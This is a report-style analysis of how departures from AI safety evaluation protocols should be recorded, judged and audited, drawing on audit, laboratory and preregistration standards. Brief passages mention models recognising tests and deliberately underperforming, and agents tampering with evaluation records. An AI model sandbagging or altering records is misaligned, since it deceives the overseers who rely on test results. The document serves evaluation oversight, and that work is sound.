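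A small error can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Similarly, one wrongly marked task in an evaluation decides the outcome when the score is 19, though it hardly matters when the score is 5. A team could set a threshold in advance, such as three tasks, and also treat any smaller departure as material if it could move the score across the pass mark.

An auditor's opinion depends on how much of the financial statements a material problem affects, and on whether the auditor found an error or lacked the evidence to tell if there was one.

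| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for the stated problem. An evaluator might accept a developer's claim about hacking except for attacks on wireless networks, if the ten tasks testing those attacks did not load. The exception has to be specific enough to change how people use the result. A scorer that misread answers throughout the test would justify an adverse opinion, and missing logs for most runs would justify a disclaimer.

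### How the rules compare

| Rule | Main question | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Important deviations (ICH) | Might it significantly affect the data or the participants? | The sponsor |
| GLP | Did someone intend it, and how did it affect the study? | The study director |
| Klimisch categories | How far can others trust the study? | Whoever assesses the study |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Is it documented, justified, authorised and accepted? | The laboratory and its customer |
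| Materiality | Could it change a reader's decision? | An independent auditor |

These questions can have different answers for the same departure. Suppose a model solved 14 of 100 tasks, and two of the tasks it failed had accidentally run with half the planned tokens. The laboratory broke ISO/IEC 17025 because nobody authorised the change, but the score could have been at most 16, so an auditor would probably call the error immaterial. If everyone had instead agreed to halve the limit for all 100 tasks because of a weak technical argument, the paperwork would be in order, but the results would no longer support the claim that the model cannot do more.

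If evaluators raise the pass mark from 20 to 25 after the model has solved 22 tasks, every score stays the same, so a rule based only on data quality would not flag the change. An auditor would still flag it because it reverses the decision.

Whether a result is still usable should therefore depend on how the departure affects the claim. Authorisation mainly guards against convenient choices, and it can only do that if it comes from someone who doesn't benefit from the outcome and hasn't seen the data.

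### Limits of the comparison

Hong and colleagues have already applied trial rules to AI in their biology trial, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers studies of the same kind. The rules suit these studies because the participants are people and access to a model is assigned at random, but they fit less well when the model is the test subject.

Most older rules rely on settled methods. A chemist who departs from an OECD test guideline knows what the guideline requires, and other laboratories have used it many times. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that it can perform a method properly before using it. AI evaluators often write the method and the protocol together for a single model. On a strict reading of the Klimisch categories, such a test could rarely rank above "reliable with restrictions", even if the team followed its protocol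 perfectly. An AI version of Good Laboratory Practice could ensure that a team kept good records, but not that its tasks measured hacking ability.

The test subject can also change faster in an AI evaluation. A provider can update a hosted model overnight, whereas a properly stored chemical stays the same, and GLP requires records of its identity and stability. Trial sponsors can wait for an ethics board to review an amendment, but an evaluator with a week before a release may not have time for such a review. FDA guidance suggests a partial remedy: build flexibility into the protocol so that fewer deviations occur. An AI protocol could say in advance what happens if the provider replaces the model after 60 tasks.

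The hardest difference from clinical trials is that evaluators may need to hide the test itself from the model. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often or deliberately do badly, and it might not do either after release. Patients can also respond to being in a trial, and blinding hides only which treatment they are getting. E9(R1) can help a team decide how to count refusals, but it can't show whether the model refused because it recognised the test.

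Models can also interfere with the records, as agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face. Laboratory rules guard against careless or dishonest staff, but they don't need to guard against the chemical being tested, which cannot alter the records. Evaluators who adopt GLP's rules on raw data would therefore need to keep those data where the model cannot reach them.

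## Rules proposed for preregistered research and AI evaluations

Psychologists, like AI evaluators, often design a new method for each study. Many now preregister their plans, so they have had to work out what to do when a registered plan goes wrong. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, proposes judging a deviation by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. By this standard, a deviation can improve a study as well as damage it. Psychologists use "deviation" for any difference from the registered plan, including dated changes made before data collection, which this report calls amendments.

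### Severity and validity

The severity of a test is its capacity to show that a claim is false if it is false. Lakens takes the idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) describes the severity of a statistical test as the probability that the result would have fitted the claim less well if the claim were false.

Suppose the model in the 100-task example solves 14 tasks, and the developer claims that its long-run success rate on such tasks is below 20 percent. If the true rate were exactly 20 percent, the model would solve more than 14 tasks about 92 percent of the time, so the claim has passed a test with a severity of about 92 percent. If the developer had instead run the whole test three times and reported only the lowest score, 14, that score would support the claim less well, because a model with a true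 rate of 20 percent would score above 14 in all three runs only about 78 percent of the time (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92).

Lakens's textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". If all 100 tasks in an evaluation use software that nobody has run for ten years, the evaluation may severely test a claim about those tasks, but an inference about attacks on modern networks could still be wrong.

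Researchers sometimes have to give up some severity to gain validity. Lakens accepts this if they can argue convincingly that the registered analysis would have had low validity. Gringras had such a reason for replacing his mislabelled sycophancy questions. Choosing new questions gave him some freedom, but no result on the old ones could have supported a claim about sycophancy.

Other deviations make a test more severe. In one of Lakens's examples, a team forgot to plan for participants who were too drunk to respond meaningfully. He expects most researchers to see a change of plan as an improvement, presumably because meaningless answers can hide a real effect. Similarly, a network outage during a safety evaluation might make 15 of the 100 tasks unsolvable, under a protocol that counts every unsolved task as a failure. The outage would lower even a dangerous model's score, so rerunning those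 tasks makes the test better at exposing a false claim of safety.

Lakens lists five reasons for deviating. The examples in the table apply them to AI evaluations.

| Reason | Possible example in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| An unforeseen event | The provider withdraws the model judge |
| An error in the registration | The task list contains the same task twice |
| Missing information | The protocol has no rule for empty answers |
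| A violated assumption that nobody had tested | Repeated runs turn out not to be independent |
| A false auxiliary hypothesis (a supporting assumption, for example about the instruments) | The judge turns out to disagree with human scorers |

Having one of these reasons doesn't make a deviation acceptable. Researchers still have to say when, where and why they deviated, and assess how the deviation affected severity and validity.

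### A form for reporting deviations

Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer a standard table for reporting deviations, with one row for each. They cite a review of 27 preregistered psychology studies in which 25 had deviated from their plans, and 9 of those 25 disclosed none of their deviations.

Each row quotes the plan's original wording and describes what the researchers did instead. It also gives the deviation's type, reason, timing and likely effect on how readers should interpret the results. In a worked example, the researchers planned to divide participants' ages by 10 but did not. This changed only the units of the result, so it could not affect the direction or significance of any finding.

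The form distinguishes five times at which a deviation can occur: before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone has accessed the data, after access but before anyone knows the planned result, and after that result is known. The last three differ in how much the evaluator knows. An evaluator who has read some logs but has not yet counted the solved tasks knows more than one who has seen nothing, but less than one who has seen the total.

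A separate part of the table covers "unregistered steps", which are decisions the researchers had to make because the plan was vague or didn't cover them. For example, a protocol might allow three attempts per task without specifying whether a crashed attempt counts. Deciding that later doesn't contradict the protocol, but it leaves as much room for a convenient choice as a deviation does.

Willroth and Atherton consider a deviation probably justifiable if it is strictly necessary or clearly improves the research. Otherwise, they suggest keeping the registered analysis as the main one and reporting the alternative beside it. They advise against arbitrary changes, such as switching from a two-sided test to a one-sided one. Lakens's chapter shows that if researchers make that switch whenever the two-sided p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10, their false-positive rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent.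 Raising a pass mark after a model has exceeded it is the same kind of change. Researchers should also leave the registration alone once the results are known and report the change in the table.

Willroth and Atherton emailed 170 editors of psychology journals and analysed 34 responses. The editors rated how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average rating was 3.3 for a disclosed deviation and 1.3 for a hidden one that reviewers had found. Editors who answer a survey about preregistration may care about it more than most, but the difference is large.

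Researchers have less reason to disclose departures from the protocol if they don't expect anyone to check. *RegCheck* cites a survey in which only 34.3 percent of reviewers for medical journals had looked at information in a trial registry during the previous two years.

### Objections to allowing deviations

Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that a registered plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense only if the researchers may not deviate from it. Suppose a team plans an ordinary t-test, which assumes that two groups vary equally, but switches to Welch's version if the data break that assumption. Over many repetitions of the study, the team would use both tests, which gives it more chances of a false finding. Other samples would prompt other sensible changes. Nobody can calculate the risk of a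 false finding, because nobody knows how many different tests the team would use.

The objection applies even to a team that follows its plan exactly, if the team would have deviated had the data looked different. Forbidding deviations does not solve the problem, because a fixed test will be invalid for some samples. According to Rubin, researchers can avoid the problem by limiting their inference to the analysis they used and to populations like the sample they observed. They can then no longer claim that their procedure is wrong at most 5 percent of the time in the long run.

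Rubin shows that the extra risk has no exact value, but it may still be small. The ordinary t-test and Welch's test usually agree, so switching between them adds little risk. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by planning for likely problems. Willroth and Atherton recommend registering decision trees that specify what to do if, for example, a measure proves unreliable. If the answers are stored, a team can also run every analysis it might reasonably have chosen. Lakens suggests a similar comparison, though Rubin replies that it leaves out the changes other samples would have prompted.

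Some evidence suggests that registration helps even when researchers don't follow it perfectly. Lakens cites a comparison of heart treatment trials in which 17 of 30 found a significant effect before researchers had to register their main outcome, and only 2 of 25 did afterwards. Researchers probably didn't keep to their plans in all of the later trials, because in research cited by Rubin on about 1,100 mainly clinical trials, between 41 and 75 percent had changed at least one outcome. Other things may have changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

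A more basic objection is that severity in Mayo's sense may be the wrong standard. Lakens presents preregistration as part of Karl Popper's philosophy, in which science advances by trying to refute its theories. But Popper measured severity differently:

severity = P(e given h and b) / P(e given b)

Here e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. The formula compares how likely the evidence is with and without the hypothesis, regardless of how the researcher selected the hypothesis or the evidence. Rubin concludes that preregistration doesn't help anyone judge severity as Popper defined it. Many Bayesian statisticians likewise hold that the evidence in a dataset does not depend on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data.

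Mayo replies that the evidence may look the same on such a measure while the chance of a false conclusion grows. That chance matters for decisions about releasing AI models, because a regulator needs to know how often a developer's way of testing would clear a dangerous model. This depends on what the developer does when it dislikes a result.

### Repairs to evaluation software

The psychologists' rules mostly concern statistical analysis and give little guidance on faulty code. Chen and colleagues observe that modern protocols include programs, which have bugs. They classify each repair by the kind of defect and by whether the team had collected data by then.

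| Kind of defect | Where the fault lies | Their example | Data at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The software that runs the study | The scheduling study crashed | 37 pairs of problems |
| Feasibility | The settings in the plan | No payment rule could keep within the budget | None |
| Correctness | The measurement | Scoring one rule altered the test data for the next | None |

A team that repairs its protocol before collecting data loses little work, since it only has to discard a trial run, but the repair can still leave room for choice. In the task-assignment study, the plan allowed for 50, 80 or 100 tasks, and the team found that none of these numbers gave an informative test. It chose 60 instead and recorded its reasoning, but no rule fixed the new number beforehand. Chen and colleagues call this an open problem. In a safety evaluation, a team replacing unworkable hacking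 tasks could choose new ones that it expects its model to fail.

A repair made after data collection requires a statement that the change did not affect the existing data (a "non-impact claim") and a check that others can repeat. The scheduling study, for example, crashed because its program redrew training problems whose baseline had no workable schedule but did not redraw held-out problems with the same defect.

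After extending the redraw to held-out problems, the team checked the 37 existing pairs and found that all their held-out baselines were workable. This is good evidence that the corrected program would have produced the same pairs, because the repair acts only when a baseline is unworkable. That reasoning assumes the engineers changed nothing else by accident. Regenerating the pairs with the corrected program and comparing the files would test this assumption.

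Chen and colleagues published the stored problems and the code for the check. They note that the check shows the baselines in the first 37 pairs were workable but doesn't rule out other faults in those pairs. The check is also a program that may contain bugs, so they want such checks to be short and independently testable.

Suppose the software in the 100-task test crashes on task 61 because it cannot open a large file, and an engineer fixes the code that loads the tasks. The team can load the first 60 tasks with the old and new code and show that the model would receive identical files. Rerunning the model on those tasks would be a weaker check, because its answers can vary between runs even with the same software.

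In their protocols, Chen and colleagues prohibit any change to a criterion, a threshold or the scoring after data collection. They argue that a fault in the measurement can invisibly corrupt every result, and that no check can then certify the old numbers. But they repaired only the crash after data collection, so they call their reasoning about the other two kinds of defect conjecture.

They did once revise a rule after seeing results, in a separate analysis that compared the studies. The rule grouped results by the size of an improvement and did not work for results that showed no improvement. They announced the revision before rerunning the analysis and acknowledge that the ban would have prohibited such a change within a single study.

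All three studies are simulations from one research programme, and the people who made the repairs also classified them. Chen and colleagues based their nine-item checklist on the same three cases, so every item being useful at least once doesn't show that the list is complete. No outside team has tested the checklist. Some items would suit safety evaluations well, such as the rule that software must return "uncertain" if it cannot evaluate an answer. Without that rule, a model judge that crashed on the most alarming answers could record them as safe.

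### Scoring errors found after the test

The ban is hardest to defend when the planned scoring is wrong. Suppose software scores the 100-task test by comparing each answer with the contents of the hidden file. The model scores 14, below the pass mark of 20. An engineer then notices that the software rejects correct answers that end with a stray space. The team removes the spaces and rescores the stored answers, and the model's score rises to 21.

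Under a strict ban on departures, the score would stay at 14 and the developer would release a model that had reached the danger threshold. Under Lakens's criterion, the team should use 21. This makes the inference more valid, because the new score counts tasks that the model did solve. It also makes the test more severe, because the test can now reveal that a claim of safety is false when the bug would have hidden this.

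The argument for the ban also doesn't fit this case very well. In the task-assignment study, scoring one rule changed the data used to test the next, so the original measurements could not have been corrected. Here the scoring software only read the model's answers, so the team can replace the old scores with correct ones and doesn't have to certify the old ones.

By Chen and colleagues' definitions, a repair that makes a fixed criterion work as written does not change the criterion. Removing a stray space could count as such a repair if the protocol defines a task as solved when the model submits the contents of the file. But Chen and colleagues also call any change to scoring after data collection presumptively unverifiable, which suggests that they would reject this repair.

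A defender of the ban could tell the team to discard the data and run a new test with corrected software, which is the right remedy if nobody stored the answers. If the answers are intact, a new test mainly adds another element of chance. A model with an independent 21 percent chance of solving each task would score below 20 about 36 percent of the time, so a developer who disliked the corrected score could ask for a new test and have that chance of clearing the model.

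Re-scoring is reasonably safe under these conditions:

- The stored answers are complete, and neither the staff nor the model could have altered them.
- The faulty scores did not affect what the model did during the test.
- The written protocol or an outside fact determines the correct score.
- The team re-scores every answer and reports the old and new totals.

The second condition fails if the software told the model whether each answer was right. A model that had found the correct contents but got an error message might have abandoned a good approach and submitted something else. The stored answers would then have been produced under different test conditions, so the team would have to rerun the affected tasks.

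Mayo's work helps explain the third condition. She argues that a test can be severe even if researchers chose the hypothesis after looking at the data. For example, investigators who search a full DNA database and find a match have used the data to select a suspect, but the match is still strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. She also cites the eclipse observations of 1919, where scientists used the same data to identify what had blurred one set of observations and to test that explanation.

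Comparing an answer with a long random string in a hidden file is similar, because a model is extremely unlikely to guess the string. Rewording a model judge's instructions after seeing the result is very different, because the wording alone can determine whether a model meets a limit, as Zhang's experiment showed. A developer could probably find a "correction" that gave the verdict it wanted.

A team that re-scores only some answers can also reach the wrong verdict, even if every correction is accurate. Suppose the scoring software accepts 22 of a model's answers, and the developer checks only those. The developer finds that three are wrong and reports a score of 19. If the software also rejected four correct answers, the true score is 23.

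The ban usefully protects the public from corrections that lower a worrying score, but it does harm if an error has already made the score too low. A safety protocol could accept a correction that raises the score if the team re-scores the stored answers, but require an independent scorer or a new test before accepting one that lowers it. This would tend to push scores upwards, so a team comparing two models should apply the same corrections to both, whether they raise or lower the scores.

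### Guidelines for randomised trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists deviations from research plans among the details that such studies often omit or report poorly. It treats this as a transparency problem, because others need to know what the researchers did before they can judge the findings. Its principles are mainly for working out which claims a study can support, so they help more with interpreting a result after a deviation than with deciding whether to deviate.

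Some of its advice would prevent deviations. It recommends that researchers use the same model version for the whole study and monitor whether participants follow the instructions, since people in the comparison group may secretly use a model. A change of version or secret use can make it impossible to say that access to a particular model caused the difference between the groups.

The guidelines also require sensitivity analyses, which test whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. They set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the result for growing cells among regular attenders (p = 0.025) would not meet that threshold.

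Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces false positives, which in a safety study are usually findings that a harmless model helps people do something dangerous. The stricter threshold also makes real help harder to detect unless the trial is larger, so a result that does not reach significance at 0.005 is even weaker evidence of safety than one that does not reach it at 0.05.

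### Committing to test a model that does not exist yet

Ordinary preregistration offers weak protection if researchers can privately try many prompts on a released model and then register the one that gives the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, proposes that researchers run the registered test on the first eligible model released after registration.

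Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known answers. In one task, language models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a collection from 2020, when presumably none existed. In the other, the models judged which of two consecutive days of food diaries contained fewer calories, where neither day should come out lower more than half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings to push the models towards false findings.

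A combination counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or, for the diaries, chose the later day in at least 53 percent of pairs. When a combination succeeded on one model, it failed on the next model 73.9 percent of the time for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries. The failure rate was still at least 60 percent when the researcher strategically chose which combination to register.

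The 53 percent threshold is low, since a significance test on the 100 pairs would require about 59 percent. Some of the successes may therefore have been small shifts that would often disappear on a second model by chance, although Thomas and colleagues report that the protection remained substantial in several further checks. In the registered test, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one, Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 42 to nearly 100 percent. This interval assumes that the cases are independent, which they may not be because they all involve the same new model.

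The rule for choosing the model has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply. Researchers can list eligible model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. They also need to state how many unusable answers would justify switching to another model. Otherwise, they could reject a model for "poor output" when they simply dislike its results, and try another in the hope of better ones.

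A developer can't use this method to decide whether to release a model it already has, because a result for the next model doesn't answer that question. An outside evaluator can use part of the idea by registering a protocol before getting access to the model, so that it can't tune the test to get a particular result.

Fixing prompts on an older model works because prompts that manipulate one model often fail on the next. But the method has a serious problem in tests of dangerous abilities, since prompts that bring out one model's full ability may fail on the next too. A hacking test could therefore make the new model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute's practice of fixing rules for elicitation but not the final prompts would avoid this problem.

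### One departure under each rule

Suppose a model solves 22 of the 100 tasks. The developer looks through the solved tasks and finds that in three of them, an error message displayed the contents of the hidden file. The model copied the text without breaking into anything. The protocol has no rule for this, so the developer counts the three tasks as failures, reports a score of 19 and claims that the model is below the threshold.

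| Proposal | How it would treat the new score |
|---|---|
| Lakens | Three scores no longer reflect copying, which may improve validity, but the claim of safety has faced a less severe test |
| Willroth and Atherton | Report 22 and 19, and state that the change came after the result was known |
| Rubin | Nobody can calculate how often this way of testing would wrongly clear a model |
| Chen and colleagues | Reject the change, because it alters the scoring after data collection |
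| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, applied by analogy | Disclose the change and show whether the conclusion depends on it |
| Thomas and colleagues | Treat both scores as exploratory, and use the corrected test on the next eligible model |

Only the ban clearly requires the developer to keep the score of 22 and hold the model back. The reporting form and the trial guidelines would show that the scores disagree, but someone would still have to choose between them. An auditor would call the change material because it reverses the decision. The result under Lakens's criterion depends on how one weighs a gain in validity against the developer's decision to look for errors only after the model had failed, and only among the tasks the model had solved.

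However, the score of 19 counts the three copied answers as failures. The model didn't need to break into the computer in those tasks, because the answer was already on the screen, and it might have succeeded if it had needed to. The copied answers don't show whether it could solve the tasks, so there is no basis for counting them as either failures or successes. Re-scoring the stored answers can't settle this, because the fault changed what the model did.

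The model's corrected score could be from 19 to 22. The developer can find the exact score by fixing the error messages and rerunning the three tasks under the original conditions. If the model solves at least one of them, it reaches the threshold of 20.

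## Records, disclosure and who decides

The developer in the last example can rerun three tasks because it knows which three displayed the answer. An auditor reviewing the test a year later has to find those tasks in the records. If the records are incomplete, even a minor departure can leave a result that nobody can confirm or correct.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
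|---|---|
| Dated protocol | What the team planned, and so what counts as a departure |
| Change log | What the team changed, when and why, and which results it had seen by then |
| Model and software versions | Whether every run tested the same model with the same code |
| Configuration of each run | Which runs had a wrong setting |
| Full transcripts | Whether the wrong setting made a difference, and whether the team can correct the score |
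| Excluded runs, with reasons | Whether the exclusions favoured one result |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to keep full logs of what the model did and how any model judge scored it. They should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test software. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging, development or final run before the run starts, because a team that adds the label afterwards could reclassify a disappointing final run as a development run.

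A change log entry can be short. If the team in the 100-task example halves the token limit, it could write that it made the change at 14:10 on 9 March to save money, after 60 tasks were complete but before anyone had seen their scores. If the team wrote only "token limit adjusted", an auditor couldn't tell which runs to check or whether the results could have prompted the change.

### When a record is missing

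Suppose the model solves 14 of 100 tasks, below the pass mark of 20. Afterwards, an engineer remembers that someone halved the token limit for part of an afternoon. If the team saved the configuration of each run, an auditor can look up the affected runs and may find that only two of them failed. With the full limit, the model would then have solved at most 16 tasks, so the claim that it falls below the pass mark stands. If nobody saved the configurations, the lower limit could have affected any of the 86 failures, and the model might have solved all 100 tasks.

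Transcripts can partly make up for the missing configurations. Suppose that in 70 of the failed runs the model used more than 500,000 tokens, so the lower limit can't have applied. In another 12, it submitted a wrong answer long before it reached 500,000, so the limit probably made no difference. That leaves four runs the limit could have affected, and a worst case of 18. An auditor who had only the final scores could not have ruled out any of the failed runs.

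Deleted runs are harder to reconstruct. Suppose the team restarted eight of the failed tasks after what it calls technical errors, and kept only the second attempts. If the model had solved all eight the first time, its score would have been 22. An auditor could use the original error messages to check whether the crashes were real, but without them would have to rely on the team's account. If software numbers every run automatically, a deletion at least leaves a visible gap in the numbering.

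Missing data can also be miscounted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks of automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's summary of a survey on its internal use of models had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR called this a significant issue and recommended a larger sample. Someone who saw only the totals could not have found the mistake, because the totals did not separate missing responses counted as "no" from actual "no" answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, reported no remaining issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

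### Dates that outsiders can check

Whether a change was an amendment or a deviation depends on when the team made it, so an auditor needs documents that include the date of each change.

A file hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash, so an auditor who has the hash of the original protocol can check that the copy they receive is identical. But the hash does not contain a date. The date usually comes from the team's own computer, and anyone who controls that computer can change its clock.

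Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes, can also show their order. In Git, the most common system, each saved version contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can insert a version in the middle without changing every later hash. However, a team that controls the whole history can rebuild it from the beginning with new dates, and an outsider who never saw the old history couldn't tell. This is why outsiders can't verify the date of Sunkavalli's protocol.

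A third party can solve this problem by receiving the protocol, or just its hash, and recording the time. Depositing only the hash lets the team keep the protocol secret until the test is over. The deposit proves that the file existed by that date, but not that the team had yet to see any data or that it deposited only one protocol. To check whether the team could have seen data earlier, an auditor could look at the provider's record of when the team first used the model. A developer could also deposit one version with a pass mark of 20 and another with 25, and later reveal whichever suits its result. A public registry that lists every deposit makes this easier to spot.

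Anthropic's dated public log of changes to its own safety and security goals shows the value and limits of a record that no third party keeps. In an entry from 29 July 2026, Anthropic moved a deadline from 15 to 30 September, explained that the earlier date was a typing error, and referred to the goal as set on 5 May. Readers can compare the two entries, so the log is much better than a silent correction. But Anthropic controls both entries, so a sceptic would want a copy of the May page saved by someone else.

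### What existing guidance asks evaluators to report

The International Network asks evaluators to document any change they make to prompts, settings or scoring rules, why they made it, and how it affected the results. If they find a fault while running the test, they should record it and any fix, and assess whether to rerun the affected parts. The Network leaves them to decide when a fault is serious enough for a rerun. A team that decides against a rerun could support its decision with a non-impact claim and a check that others can repeat.

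The Network's guidance is for automated tests, mostly of a model's abilities. It excludes tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The standard covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the scoring method. It also says developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they preregistered those conditions. Readers could use this information to notice that a pass mark had changed. But the checklist has no separate item for departures from the protocol, so a developer could describe its final scorer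 in detail without mentioning that it had switched scorers halfway through.

To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them well. Gringras found that changing the format can itself move a score by many points, so the original benchmark's published scores are no longer a fair comparison.

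*Evaluation Cards* combines information about models, benchmarks and individual results in one public record. Reuel and colleagues based it on a review of 52 papers, and their framework has categories for adaptations during a test and for differences between runs. They limited the cards to items likely to appear in published material because people have rarely adopted reporting tools that require filling in many new fields. The cards leave out commitments made before a run, pilot runs and fixes made partway through, which Reuel and colleagues assign to preregistration systems. An auditor would therefore need the evaluation team's preregistration and change log as well as the card.

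Their data also show that outsiders can seldom check one result against another, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Some of those differences may come from departures from the protocol and others from different protocols, but nobody can tell which without records of the runs.

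Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of what it can do. The 100-task hacking test would not count under that definition. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results, checking model judges against human experts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. Readers who also have the protocol can check the documented configuration against it for departures.

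### Comparing the report with the plan

Someone still has to make that comparison, which is slow. RegCheck uses language models to speed it up for published research. The user chooses which features to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome, and the software finds the relevant passages in the registration and the paper. The user then judges whether the two differ.

A tool that quotes passages from the protocol and the report, and leaves the judgment to a person, suits safety evaluations. The user can check a quoted passage against the original in seconds, but a bare verdict of "no departures" would be hard to trust. Before relying on such a tool, evaluators should measure how often it misses a departure, for example by planting ten known departures in a set of reports. The tool also can't compare something that only one document mentions. If the protocol sets a limit of one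 million tokens and the report doesn't give the limit, an auditor should treat the limit used as unknown and ask for the configurations.

### Faults discovered after delivery

An evaluator may discover a fault long after delivering a report. The SC Media commentary on Irregular called for clients to have the right to find out whether the fault affected their own runs, and a testing contract could give them that right.

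The arrangement would work much like a product recall, in which a manufacturer uses batch numbers to recall only the faulty batch. An evaluator could give each configuration an identifier, attach it to every run, and keep the records for several years. When it finds a fault in a configuration, it can search for the identifier and notify every client whose runs used that configuration, without telling one client about another's tests.

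A contract that only requires the evaluator to notify clients would achieve little without these records, because the evaluator would not know whom to notify. The contract should also give the client, or an auditor acting for it, access to the affected transcripts, and specify who pays for reruns.

A developer that has already released its model may prefer not to learn that its safety test was faulty. If the developer published the result, other people have relied on it too, so the contract could also require the evaluator to notify a regulator or publish a correction.

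### Who rules on a departure

The evaluator knows the most about a departure but may have caused it, and could lose money and damage its reputation by admitting a serious fault. An evaluator that works for a developer also has a reason to avoid decisions that would delay its client's release. The evaluator should record the departure and propose what to do about it, but is a poor choice to make the final decision when the evaluation's outcome depends on that decision.

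Developers gain the most from a lenient ruling, and they can often control what outsiders publish. Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

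In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A dispute over a departure from an evaluation protocol would raise the same question of whether a model was above or below a threshold if the result was near the pass mark, although neither report was a ruling on such a departure.

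A separate arrangement, announced in October, gives METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it considers the removal justified. None of the redactable categories obviously covers a wrong token limit or a discarded run, so METR could probably publish such a departure.

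Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. UA.News describes a three-level system in which METR is the only evaluator at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If one of them found that it had tested the wrong version of a model, it might not be able to tell the public.

Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, as KSL notes, but AI companies give it access and tokens that it also uses for its own research. It could lose these if a company disliked its rulings. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, makes money by helping businesses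 deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that the field has no settled funding system.

Auditors are also limited by how much they can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab and will leave some material unreviewed. This matters less for common faults, which a small team can find by sampling, than for rare ones, which it needs software to search for. If a wrong setting affected 2 percent of 10,000 runs, an auditor who read 150 randomly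 chosen transcripts would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected run. But Anthropic's first search for attacks on outsiders found only six runs among 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six.

An auditor who reviews only the corrected report can also miss a fault in the original. METR (2026) avoided this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, listed the differences, and recommended that readers use the first review because it covered the report as originally received. Anyone who rules on a departure could do the same with the original and corrected scores.

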